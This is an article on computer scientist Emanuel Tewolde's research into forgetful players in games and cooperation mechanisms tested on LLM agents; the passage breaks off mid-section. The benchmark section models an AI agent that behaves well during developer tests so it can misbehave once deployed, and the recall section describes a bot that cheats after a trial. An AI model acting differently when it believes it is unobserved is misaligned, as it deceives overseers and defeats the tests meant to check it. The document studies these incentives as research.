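# Emanuel Tewolde: career and research on game theory and cooperation between AI agents

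## Education, doctoral work and collaborators

Emanuel Tewolde is a computer scientist who works on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. He is a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Vincent Conitzer advises him in the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Much of his work is about players who forget, or the conditions under which AI agents with their own goals will cooperate. Some of his papers prove theorems about games, while others report experiments, lately with large language models that receive a goal and choose moves in a game (LLM agents). He has also argued, with co-authors, that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to guide how they train AI on human feedback.

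Tewolde wrote nearly all of this work with others, often senior researchers, so the views in it belong to all the co-authors, not to Tewolde in particular.

### From Darmstadt to Pittsburgh

Tewolde studied mathematics before moving to computer science. His academic website lists a bachelor's degree from the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany, and a master's from Imperial College London, both in mathematics. Before his PhD, he also worked with Fraunhofer IEE, a German energy research institute, on machine learning for renewable energy systems.

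*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) is the only known paper from his time at Imperial, and unlike most of his papers, he wrote it alone. In it, he asked how far one can alter a game's payoffs without changing its Nash equilibria, the sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. The paper may plausibly be his master's thesis or part of it, since he gave Imperial as his affiliation and thanked Sebastian van Strien, a mathematician there, for discussions. This is unconfirmed, because the acknowledgements don't mention a thesis. He also thanked Conitzer for feedback, so he was in touch with his future adviser before he arrived at Carnegie Mellon.

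Tewolde probably started his PhD in the autumn of 2022. A copy of his website from April 2024 describes him as a second-year student, and his Imperial affiliation in November 2021 makes an earlier start unlikely. The profile *Emanuel T* on The Org, an online staff directory, gives August 2022, which fits.

His stated interests shifted during the first few years. On the 2024 website he listed algorithmic game theory and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) as interests, and complexity theory and deep learning among his tools. By January 2025, in a short biography for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, he had added an emphasis on cooperation between AI systems, trustworthy AI and AI safety. He had also replaced deep learning in his list of tools with "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.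 His publications moved in roughly the same direction. The joint papers of 2023 and 2024 are mostly proofs, and the experiments with LLM agents begin in 2025.

He has also done research at Meta. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks for testing AI agents that carry out AI research, lists him under FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, and notes that he did the work at Meta. This looks like a temporary stay during his PhD. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting LLM agents to cooperate, lists only Carnegie Mellon and FOCAL as his affiliations. The latest sign of his position is an undated blog post, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, that was online by September 2026. He signs it as a PhD student in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. If he started in 2022, he entered his fifth year that autumn.

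### Games, social dilemmas and what FOCAL is for

In its simplest form, a game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players all choose at once. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, either a single action or a set of probabilities over several actions. A player who uses probabilities tries to maximize the expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomize.

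An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for every player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde and colleagues use the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

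Suppose the other player cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns 2*q* points on average, and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. Defecting therefore earns exactly one point more, whatever *q* is. The same is true for the other player, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets one point, though each would have got two if both had cooperated. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other player's by two.

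A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Conitzer's joking example is a series of conference speakers who have five minutes each. Each speaker gains a little by running over, but the session as a whole suffers.

Conitzer (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, said that his lab, FOCAL, is especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", cases in which AI systems pursuing their separate goals arrive at an outcome that is bad for all of them. The lab also studies how AI systems differ from people in ways that might help them avoid such outcomes.

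That second interest is central to the research agenda that Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, then a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, published in 2023 under the same title as the talk. They propose to build a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. They start from the view that such agents differ from the players game theorists have usually had in mind, in ways that create new opportunities as well as new problems.

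Source code is the easiest of these differences to work through. A program can read another program before acting, which people cannot do with each other's minds. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play for them, and each program can see the other's code. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets two points. A player who switches to any other program gets one point at most, because the opponent's program then defects. Both players submitting the program is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is stable even if neither player cares about the other. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004, before the agenda was written, and Tewolde and colleagues list this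 kind of open-source play among the arrangements they would still like to test on language models.

The rule is brittle, since two programs that differ by one harmless character will defect against each other. More broadly, Tewolde writes in his blog post that even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, a language model may fail to recognize it, may not choose it, or may carry it out badly. He treats this as a reason to run experiments alongside the proofs.

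Programs also differ from people in memory, which bears directly on Tewolde's early doctoral work. In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it knew or did earlier in the same game. This tends to look like a defect or a curiosity in people, but it can be an ordinary design choice in software, since a developer can erase a program's record of earlier events or run the same program many times without indicating which run it is in.

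### Fellowship and funding

FOCAL's early funding came from two closely connected sources. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, awarded the lab $500,000, which it described in its *Announcements* as its first major grant. Its list of grants dates the award from 2021 to 2025. The Center for Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million. The foundation also encouraged students who wanted to work at FOCAL to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science PhD programs, and Tewolde is now a student in the computer science department there.

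The lab's two funders are connected. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, the foundation was set up with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Macroscopic Ventures. So Macroscopic Ventures funded most of the lab directly and also set up the organization that funded the rest.

Tewolde received individual support from the foundation in January 2025 as one of its first PhD fellows. The foundation chose 16 people from 177 applications. Staff and outside experts assessed the candidates in two stages, considering the likely impact of their proposals, their academic record, and their interest in cooperation among multiple AI systems. The cohort also included Ratip Emin Berker, another of Conitzer's students at FOCAL, and Nathaniel Sauerberg, who had been a visiting scholar there. The fellowship was competitive, but the field is small,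 and the foundation was choosing partly among people from a lab it had helped to create.

The funders' names had changed only slightly by 2026. In their paper on cooperation between LLM agents, Tewolde and Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures, and the donor-advised fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn at the charity Founders Pledge. Tewolde separately acknowledges the fellowship. Their co-authors in the group of Zhijing Jin, who researches language models at the University of Toronto, had a wider set of funders, including the Cooperative AI Foundation, the German research ministry, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

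This funding probably helps explain the choice of problems, though it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. These funders want research on cooperation and safety among advanced AI systems and have paid for a lab to do it.

### Collaborators

Tewolde's co-authors fall into two loose groups, with Conitzer in both. The first group consists of theorists, most of them at Carnegie Mellon. Oesterheld worked with Tewolde on games with players who forget and on games with symmetries, where some players or actions are interchangeable. Oesterheld has since finished his PhD and works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do. Paul Goldberg, at the University of Oxford, specializes in how hard it is to compute equilibria. Tuomas Sandholm, at Carnegie Mellon, researches algorithms for solving games, including those used in programs that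 beat professional poker players.

The second group formed around Jin and works mainly with language models. A 2026 paper by the group compares cooperation mechanisms, which are changes to the rules around a social dilemma that can make cooperation rational for selfish players. It lists Tewolde and Xiao Zhang, of Jin's lab, as joint first authors and Conitzer and Jin as equal advisers. In his blog post, Tewolde credits Conitzer and Jin with shaping and driving the wider research agenda with him, and thanks Zhang and Akash Kundu for co-leading its first two studies.

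Tewolde has two unrelated co-authors named Zhang. Brian Hu Zhang co-wrote proofs about games, and Xiao Zhang works on the experiments with LLM agents. The table lists the main collaborators and selected joint papers by subject.

| Collaborator | Institution | Field | Joint papers with Tewolde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon; director of FOCAL | Game theory, social choice and AI | Players who forget (2023, 2024, 2025); social choice and human feedback (2024); game symmetries (2025); cooperation mechanisms (2026) |
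| Caspar Oesterheld | Redwood Research; formerly Carnegie Mellon | Decision theory, game theory for AI agents | Players who forget (2023, 2024); game symmetries (2025) |
| Paul Goldberg | University of Oxford | Computational complexity of games | Players who forget (2023, 2024) |
| Brian Hu Zhang | Carnegie Mellon at the time of the 2024 paper | Algorithms for games | Players who forget (2024); game symmetries (2025) |
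| Tuomas Sandholm | Carnegie Mellon | Algorithms for games | Players who forget (2024, 2025); game symmetries (2025) |
| Ioannis Anagnostides | Carnegie Mellon | Learning in games | The value of a better memory (2025) |
| Ratip Emin Berker | Carnegie Mellon; FOCAL | Game theory, computational social choice | The value of a better memory (2025) |
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto, Vector Institute and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | Language models and AI safety | LLM agents in morally charged dilemmas (2025); cooperation mechanisms (2026) |
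| Xiao Zhang | University of Toronto and Vector Institute | LLM agents | Cooperation mechanisms (2026) |

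## Proofs about games and players who forget

Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they have seen or done. This makes the mathematics much easier. For example, a computer can quickly find the best strategy in a one-player game with perfect recall. In a series of papers that began in 2023, Tewolde and his co-authors drop this assumption and ask what counts as a good strategy for a forgetful player and how hard it is to compute one.

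In these proofs, a game is a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is an action, and each endpoint has a payoff. At some points chance picks the branch, as in a dice roll. The player's decision points fall into information sets, which are groups of points that the player cannot tell apart. A strategy assigns probabilities to the actions in each information set, so the player uses the same probabilities at every point in the set.

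Absentmindedness is a special case of imperfect recall in which a single run of play passes through the same information set more than once, and the player can't tell whether it has been there before.

### The absentminded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver on a highway passes identical exits and can't remember how many have gone by. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues use a version with three exits. The driver scores 10 for leaving at the third exit, 1 for driving past all three, and 0 for leaving earlier.

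A driver with a working memory would collect 10. The absentminded driver can only choose one probability *c* of continuing and use it at every exit. The expected payoff is then

10 × *c*²(1 − *c*) + 1 × *c*³ = 10*c*² − 9*c*³.

Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. The slope of the payoff is 20*c* − 27*c*², which is zero at *c* = 0 and at *c* = 20/27. The payoff is highest at *c* = 20/27, so the driver should continue about 74% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 1.83. This strategy is ex ante optimal, meaning it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the game begins. It beats every strategy without randomness, which no strategy can do in a one-player game with perfect recall.

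The driver can also evaluate a strategy during the drive. Suppose the driver has chosen some *c*, reaches an exit and considers deviating from it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the driver assumes that this choice affects only the present exit and that the original plan holds at all the others. A strategy is a CDT equilibrium if no such one-time change would help.

Always continuing fails this test. The driver is equally likely to be at any of the three exits, so leaving just this once gives an average payoff of 10/3, compared with 1 for sticking to the plan. Always leaving (*c* = 0) passes, because a driver with that plan only ever sees the first exit, and continuing once would lead to the second exit, where the plan is to leave with a payoff of 0. Always leaving is therefore a CDT equilibrium, even though its payoff of 0 is lower than the payoff from always continuing. The only other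 CDT equilibrium is the optimal plan, *c* = 20/27.

Under the rival evidential decision theory (EDT), the driver treats the present choice as evidence about what happens at every identical exit. Always leaving is then no longer stable, because continuing with a small probability *c* at all three exits earns roughly 10*c*² instead of nothing. In general, every ex ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. EDT and CDT equilibria differ only in games with absentmindedness.

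### Forgetting as a problem about polynomials

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in *c*. In every one-player game with imperfect recall, the expected payoff is likewise a polynomial in the player's choice probabilities. The chance of reaching an endpoint is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and the expected payoff is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the payoff at its endpoint. If a path passes through one information set several times, the same probability can appear several times in the product, which produces the squares and cubes. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues build their results on this polynomial form in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

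The translation also works in the other direction, from polynomials to games. For example, suppose the polynomial is 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, with each variable between 0 and 1. The game starts by selecting one of the two terms at random, with equal probability. The player then faces one decision for each appearance of a variable in that term, and *x*, *y* and *z* are the probabilities of going left at the three kinds of decision. If the player goes left every time, the payoff is 4 for the first term and −6 for the second. Otherwise it is 0. The expected payoff is the original polynomial. Finding the best strategy for a forgetful player is therefore the same problem as maximizing a polynomial over a region of probabilities, which already has a large literature.

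The main theorem of the 2023 paper is that CDT equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of the payoff polynomial, the points from which no small permitted move raises the payoff to first order. This holds because a one-time deviation and a tiny change of strategy have matching effects. If the driver raises *c* very slightly, the chance of deviating at two exits in the same trip is negligible, so the change in payoff is essentially the sum of the effects of deviating once. This also explains why *c* = 0 is a CDT equilibrium. The driver must continue twice to earn anything, so the payoff near zero grows like 10*c*², which has zero slope at *c* = 0.

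### How hard the solutions are to find

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers think NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

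Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player can reach a given expected payoff. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had an early result of this kind in 1992, and the 2023 paper extends the hardness to very restricted games, including some with a single information set. One proof starts from a logic puzzle about whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause has three variables. In the matching game, chance picks a clause and the player sets its three variables one at a time. The player knows which variable it is setting but has forgotten the earlier ones, so it can't tailor its answers to the clause. It wins 1 if the clause holds. An expected payoff of exactly 1 is possible only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could solve these games quickly could also solve the puzzles quickly.

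No player in that game is absentminded, so ordinary forgetting is enough to make the problem hard. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the problem stays NP-hard even if the strategy only has to be near-optimal, with a fixed error of just under 1/8.

CDT equilibria are easier to find. The problem of finding one belongs to a class called CLS (Continuous Local Search), in which a solution must exist because a process of always stepping uphill in a bounded region has to stop somewhere, though it can take a very long time. Tewolde and his co-authors prove that finding a CDT equilibrium is as hard as any problem in CLS, so a fast method for very precise answers is unlikely. However, the problem can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief about NP is wrong. Gradient descent is fast enough for coarser answers, where the running time may grow in proportion to a power of 1/error.

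This gives the player some equilibrium, but it may be the worthless one from the driver example. Deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a target payoff is again NP-hard.

### Several forgetful players

With more than one player, a stable outcome may not exist. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Imperfect-Recall Games* with a penalty shoot-out adapted from a 2008 example by Philipp Wichardt. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and picks again just before kicking. The shot works only if the two picks match. Meanwhile, the goalkeeper guesses a side.

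The game has no Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, neither player could favor one side, because the other would exploit it, so both would have to choose each side half the time. But then the shooter's two picks would disagree half the time, for an average payoff of 0, while always picking left would earn 1 against this goalkeeper. If the shooter always picked left, the goalkeeper would always jump left, so that isn't an equilibrium either.

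Nash's theorem normally rules this out. It would apply here if the shooter could toss one coin in advance and follow the result at both decisions, but that would amount to remembering the result.

The table gives the main complexity results for solutions with a very small permitted error. PLS is related to CLS but has discrete uphill steps, and PPAD captures the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", and researchers believe it is harder than NP. "Complete" means a problem is in the class and as hard as anything in it.

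| Solution | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal strategy (one player) or Nash equilibrium (several) | Always exists; NP-complete to decide whether a target payoff is reachable | May not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether it does |
| EDT equilibrium | Always exists; PLS-complete to find if the number of actions per information set is fixed | May not exist; Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether it does |
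| CDT equilibrium | Always exists; CLS-complete to find | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

CDT equilibria are the easiest to find in both columns. With several forgetful players, finding one is no harder in the worst case than finding a Nash equilibrium among players who remember everything. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT a more suitable way of reasoning for agents with limited computing power. Their own examples give reason for caution. In one, a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice when making the second. Choosing right twice gives a payoff of 2, choosing left twice gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. Going left twice is an equilibrium, and it remains one even if the payoff for going right twice is raised to a million. An agent that finds an equilibrium with little computation could therefore settle on one that gives a tiny fraction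 of the best available payoff.

All the hardness results are also about worst cases. If the usual beliefs about these classes are correct, no fast algorithm can handle *every* game of a given type. The results don't show how common the hard games are, or whether they include any that people actually want to solve. The hard games in the proofs encode logic puzzles and awkward polynomials, and a game about privacy or software testing may look nothing like them. Learning about typical games requires running algorithms on them, as Tewolde and his co-authors later did with a benchmark of 61 problems.

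### What a better memory is worth

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define the value of recall as a player's payoff after gaining perfect recall divided by its payoff before. Both payoffs depend on the solution concept, such as optimal play or the worst CDT equilibrium.

Under the definition, the player regains only information they once had. In one of the paper's examples, a forgetful player can earn at most 2/3, and perfect recall raises this to 3/2. A player who could also see the outcome of a chance event would earn 2, but the extra 1/2 is excluded because it comes from new information.

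For a single player who plays optimally, memory can matter only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the player can plan the whole path in advance, so the ratio is exactly 1.

To reach the best endpoint, the driver must continue twice and then leave. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 does this with probability (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27, and no other choice of *c* does better. The bound for absentmindedness is therefore 27/4, or 6.75. The true value of recall is lower, at 10/1.83, or about 5.5, because the forgetful driver also gains a little from driving past all the exits.

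The loss can be far larger. Suppose a player must choose left for the first half of *n* rounds and right for the second half, with no memory of earlier rounds. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten rounds, a player with perfect recall is 1,024 times as likely to succeed.

A separate bound for chance depends on how widely the game tree branches at random events. If chance picks one of *n* symbols and the player must repeat it twice, but forgets it after the first time, perfect recall would multiply the player's best expected payoff by *n*. In games with both features, multiplying the two bounds gives a bound for the whole game. Computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, even with one player.

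More memory can also leave players worse off. In the paper's main example, Alice considers giving a small sum to Bobble, an investment bot, after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A Bobble that can't tell whether the trial is over does best by cooperating throughout, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and then take the money. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving both worse off by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. The example depends on Alice knowing how Bobble's memory works. If she merely believed that it forgets, Bobble would gain from secretly remembering.

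In a single-player game, there is no other player to lose trust, and extra memory can never lower the optimal payoff because the player can ignore it. But it can lower the payoff of the worst equilibrium. Perfect recall splits one information set into several, and a player following a bad plan may never reach some of them. The plan can then include a foolish choice at an unreached point, which makes avoiding that point look sensible. Berker and colleagues solve this problem for perfect recall with a stricter definition of equilibrium, which requires sensible behavior even at points the player would reach only by a slight mistake, but a partial improvement in memory can still create a worse equilibrium.

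### Equivalent games, symmetries and easier equilibria

Tewolde's other theory papers are mostly about players with no memory problems. The earliest is the 2021 paper on payoff changes that leave a game's Nash equilibria alone. One can multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number, or add a bonus that depends only on what the *other* players do, since neither affects which action is best. Tewolde proved that, among transformations that change each player's payoff in each outcome separately, no others work for every game. Cubing all the payoffs, for instance, keeps their order but can change a player's choice. A sure payoff of 1 is as good as an even gamble between 2 and 0, but after cubing, the gamble is worth 4 on average and the sure payoff is still 1. In the version published at the IJCAI conference in 2024, Tewolde and Conitzer also showed that, with three or more players, it is co-NP-hard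 to decide whether two given games have the same best responses.

Tewolde's work on symmetries also relates to players who forget. A symmetry is a way of relabeling players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, an AAAI conference paper, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that detecting whether a game has any symmetry beyond the trivial one is as hard as detecting whether a network does. No fast algorithm for the network problem was known when they wrote, though few researchers expect it to be NP-hard.

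They also study equilibria in which symmetric actions get equal probability. Suppose two strangers each pick a color and score only if they match. Three colors pay 12 and red pays 10. Nothing distinguishes the three better colors, so players who respect the symmetry must pick each of them with equal probability. Choosing only among those three earns 4 on average, so both players do better by picking red. Finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is PPAD-complete in general and CLS-complete in team games, where all players share one payoff. The CLS result uses the proofs about forgetting, because a player who meets the same decision several times without knowing it is mathematically close to a team of identical copies who each meet it once. The problem becomes easy in two-player zero-sum games, or when there are so many symmetries that few distinct choices remain.

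Tewolde also co-wrote two 2025 papers on solutions that are easier to compute because they allow a probability distribution over joint strategies. The first, for the EC conference, is about Φ-equilibria, where Φ is a set of rules for departing from a recommended strategy and no player gains by applying any of them. A larger Φ gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation. The second, for ICML, is about expected variational inequalities. Solving an ordinary variational inequality means finding a point from which no permitted move goes in an improving direction, such as a KKT point. The expected version requires only a distribution over points that meets this condition on average. Tewolde and co-authors show how to find such a distribution in polynomial time, even when finding a single point is hard.

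## Experiments with algorithms and language-model agents

In February 2026, Tewolde (first author) and four co-authors published a benchmark of one-player games with imperfect recall and compared eight algorithms on 61 of its problems. His other recent experiments mostly put language models in social dilemmas.

### Sixty-one problems for forgetful players

The benchmark has three types of problem. In the first, a developer tests an AI agent in simulations that look exactly like real use, and the agent doesn't remember earlier tests. The developer would learn little from the tests if the agent could recognize them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests.

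Suppose the agent earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed, 1 for behaving well, and nothing if a test catches it misbehaving. The developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. An agent that behaves well with probability *c* at every decision has an expected payoff of

(1/5 + 4*c*/25 + 16*c*²/25) × (10 − 9*c*).

The first factor is the chance of reaching deployment, and the second is the average payoff there. Their product is highest at about *c* = 0.55. So even an agent that gets a higher payoff from misbehaving does best by behaving well slightly more than half the time, whereas without tests it would always misbehave.

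The second type resembles the game Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. It models systems bound by privacy rules, such as a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and must delete what it learns about everyone else. The third type consists of randomly generated games, included so that the benchmark isn't limited to hand-picked cases. The largest games have over 20 million nodes.

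Most of the algorithms look for a CDT equilibrium, a plan that no one-time deviation improves. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The user has to choose the step size.

Regret matching doesn't require choosing a step size. An action's regret is how much more it would earn than the player's current mix of actions. The algorithm keeps a running total of each action's regret and sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. A variant called RM⁺ also resets negative totals to zero after each update.

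The absentminded driver problem illustrates how RM⁺ works. Suppose the driver starts with a 50% chance of continuing at each exit. Summed over the three exits, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, continuing once is worth 5.75, leaving once is worth 2.5, and the current mix is worth 4.125. Only continuing has positive regret, so the first update raises the chance of continuing to 100%. This is too high, and the second update cuts it to 19%. The next four updates raise it to 38%, 55%, 68% and then 74%, which is optimal to the nearest percent.

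The table compares RM⁺ with gradient descent, a more adaptive gradient method called AMSGrad, and Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the best strategy overall. The time limit was four hours for most problems.

| Algorithm | Problems on which it finished | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
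| RM⁺ | 90% | 71% |

Gurobi couldn't finish on games with more than about 100,000 nodes, or about 20,000 outside the simulation type. On the smaller problems reported individually, it took minutes to find strategies that the other methods matched in seconds. So the faster methods didn't get stuck on those problems in the poor equilibria that concern theorists. But the paper shows that they can, by constructing a game in which gradient descent and regret matching both end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff.

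Regret matching did better in the comparison even though it ran without tuning, while gradient descent got the best of four step sizes on each problem and AMSGrad the best of 27 settings. The paper describes regret matching's speed advantage over gradient descent as often "orders of magnitude". But in the individual results in the main text, RM⁺ was less than ten times as fast where both methods finished, and it was slower on a few small problems. On one simulation game with four million nodes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. Gradient descent also ran out of time on several problems that RM⁺ solved.

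### Four mechanisms for cooperation

Tewolde and Xiao Zhang led the five-person team behind *CoopEval*, published at the ICML conference in 2026. The team tested how well four cooperation mechanisms work on selfish players in four social dilemmas.

With *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Consider the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and let δ be the chance of another round. Each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 2 points a round, or 2/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting earns 3 points now and 1 point in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

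2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The experiments used δ = 0.8, where cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting is worth 7. The models saw only the last three rounds, but that is enough to make defecting unprofitable. A defector gains one point immediately but loses one point in each of the next three rounds, an expected loss of about 1.95 points given the chance that play ends.

With *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. If Alice defects against Bob because he is a known cheat, a simple record may lead her next partner to take her for a cheat too. The researchers therefore tested one version that showed only the partner's own past rounds and another that also showed the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

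With *mediation*, a player can delegate its decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1.

*Contracts* attach payments to actions and take effect only if every player signs. Suppose a contract lets each player who cooperates collect 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 2 points. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does.

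Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, mediation and contracts can sustain the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. The simpler version of reputation has a weaker guarantee, because it may rely on threats that players wouldn't want to carry out. The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria, and everyone always defecting remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

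### What the models did

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The instructions told each to maximize its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
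- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but the lower bidder gets 2 extra and the higher bidder loses 2. Undercutting drives both toward 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The researchers ran every combination of models in every game three times, except under reputation, where partners had to vary. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote and proposed its own mediator or contract, and all of them voted on which proposal to use.

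The table gives average scores across the four games, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
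| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The last column shows a simulation of users gradually switching to better-performing models. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, those that score above average gain share and the others lose it. With no mechanism, this drives out the more cooperative GPT-4o, and the average score falls further. Under mediation, models that delegate and do well with each other gain share. GPT-4o loses share because it often failed to delegate when it should have, and scored only 0.24. The models don't learn during the simulation, and only their shares change. The scores near 1 therefore show that cooperative models can outcompete the others in this group, but a new model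 built to exploit them might do better.

The researchers were surprised by how widely the mechanisms differed, since in theory all of them can sustain full cooperation with simple strategies. This is perhaps because the mechanisms leave the players with problems of different difficulty. Once a good contract is in force, each model faces a single decision with an obvious best answer. Under repetition, it has to predict how a partner will react over many rounds. Under reputation, it has to interpret a branching record of games between strangers. The models did this badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Adding more of the record lowered the average score, even though the theorem's guarantee is stronger for the version with the fuller record.

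Contracts also change the game more than the other mechanisms do. They need someone to enforce the payments and a currency that both sides value, so despite their higher score, they aren't always the best choice where repetition is available. Claude also did badly with contracts in the public goods game, averaging 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this average varied a lot between runs. According to the paper, Claude was sometimes "overly nice".

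Three runs per combination is too few to say much about any particular match-up, as the authors acknowledge, so they rely on averages. Some of these are close enough that their order is uncertain, such as those for repetition and mediation, whose margins of error (±0.14 and ±0.08) overlap. Results also differed greatly between games, which the averages don't show. Under the simpler form of reputation, the models achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain from cooperation in the trust game and almost none in the traveler's dilemma. All four games are small, the prompt states the payoffs, and newer models have since superseded the ones tested. The evidence is stronger for the broad result, that current models defect without a mechanism and cooperate much more with a suitable one, than for the exact ranking.

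### When a longer memory hurts

The models in those experiments received at most a few rounds of history. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), on which Tewolde is sixth of ten authors, tested the effect of much longer histories. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and had access to between 0 and 80 past rounds. The study covered seven open models and the same four types of game, for a total of 28 pairings of model and game.

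With no history, most models rarely cooperated. Seeing a couple of rounds usually increased cooperation a great deal. In 18 of the 28 pairings, cooperation then fell as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. The other ten pairings were classified as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more as the history grew.

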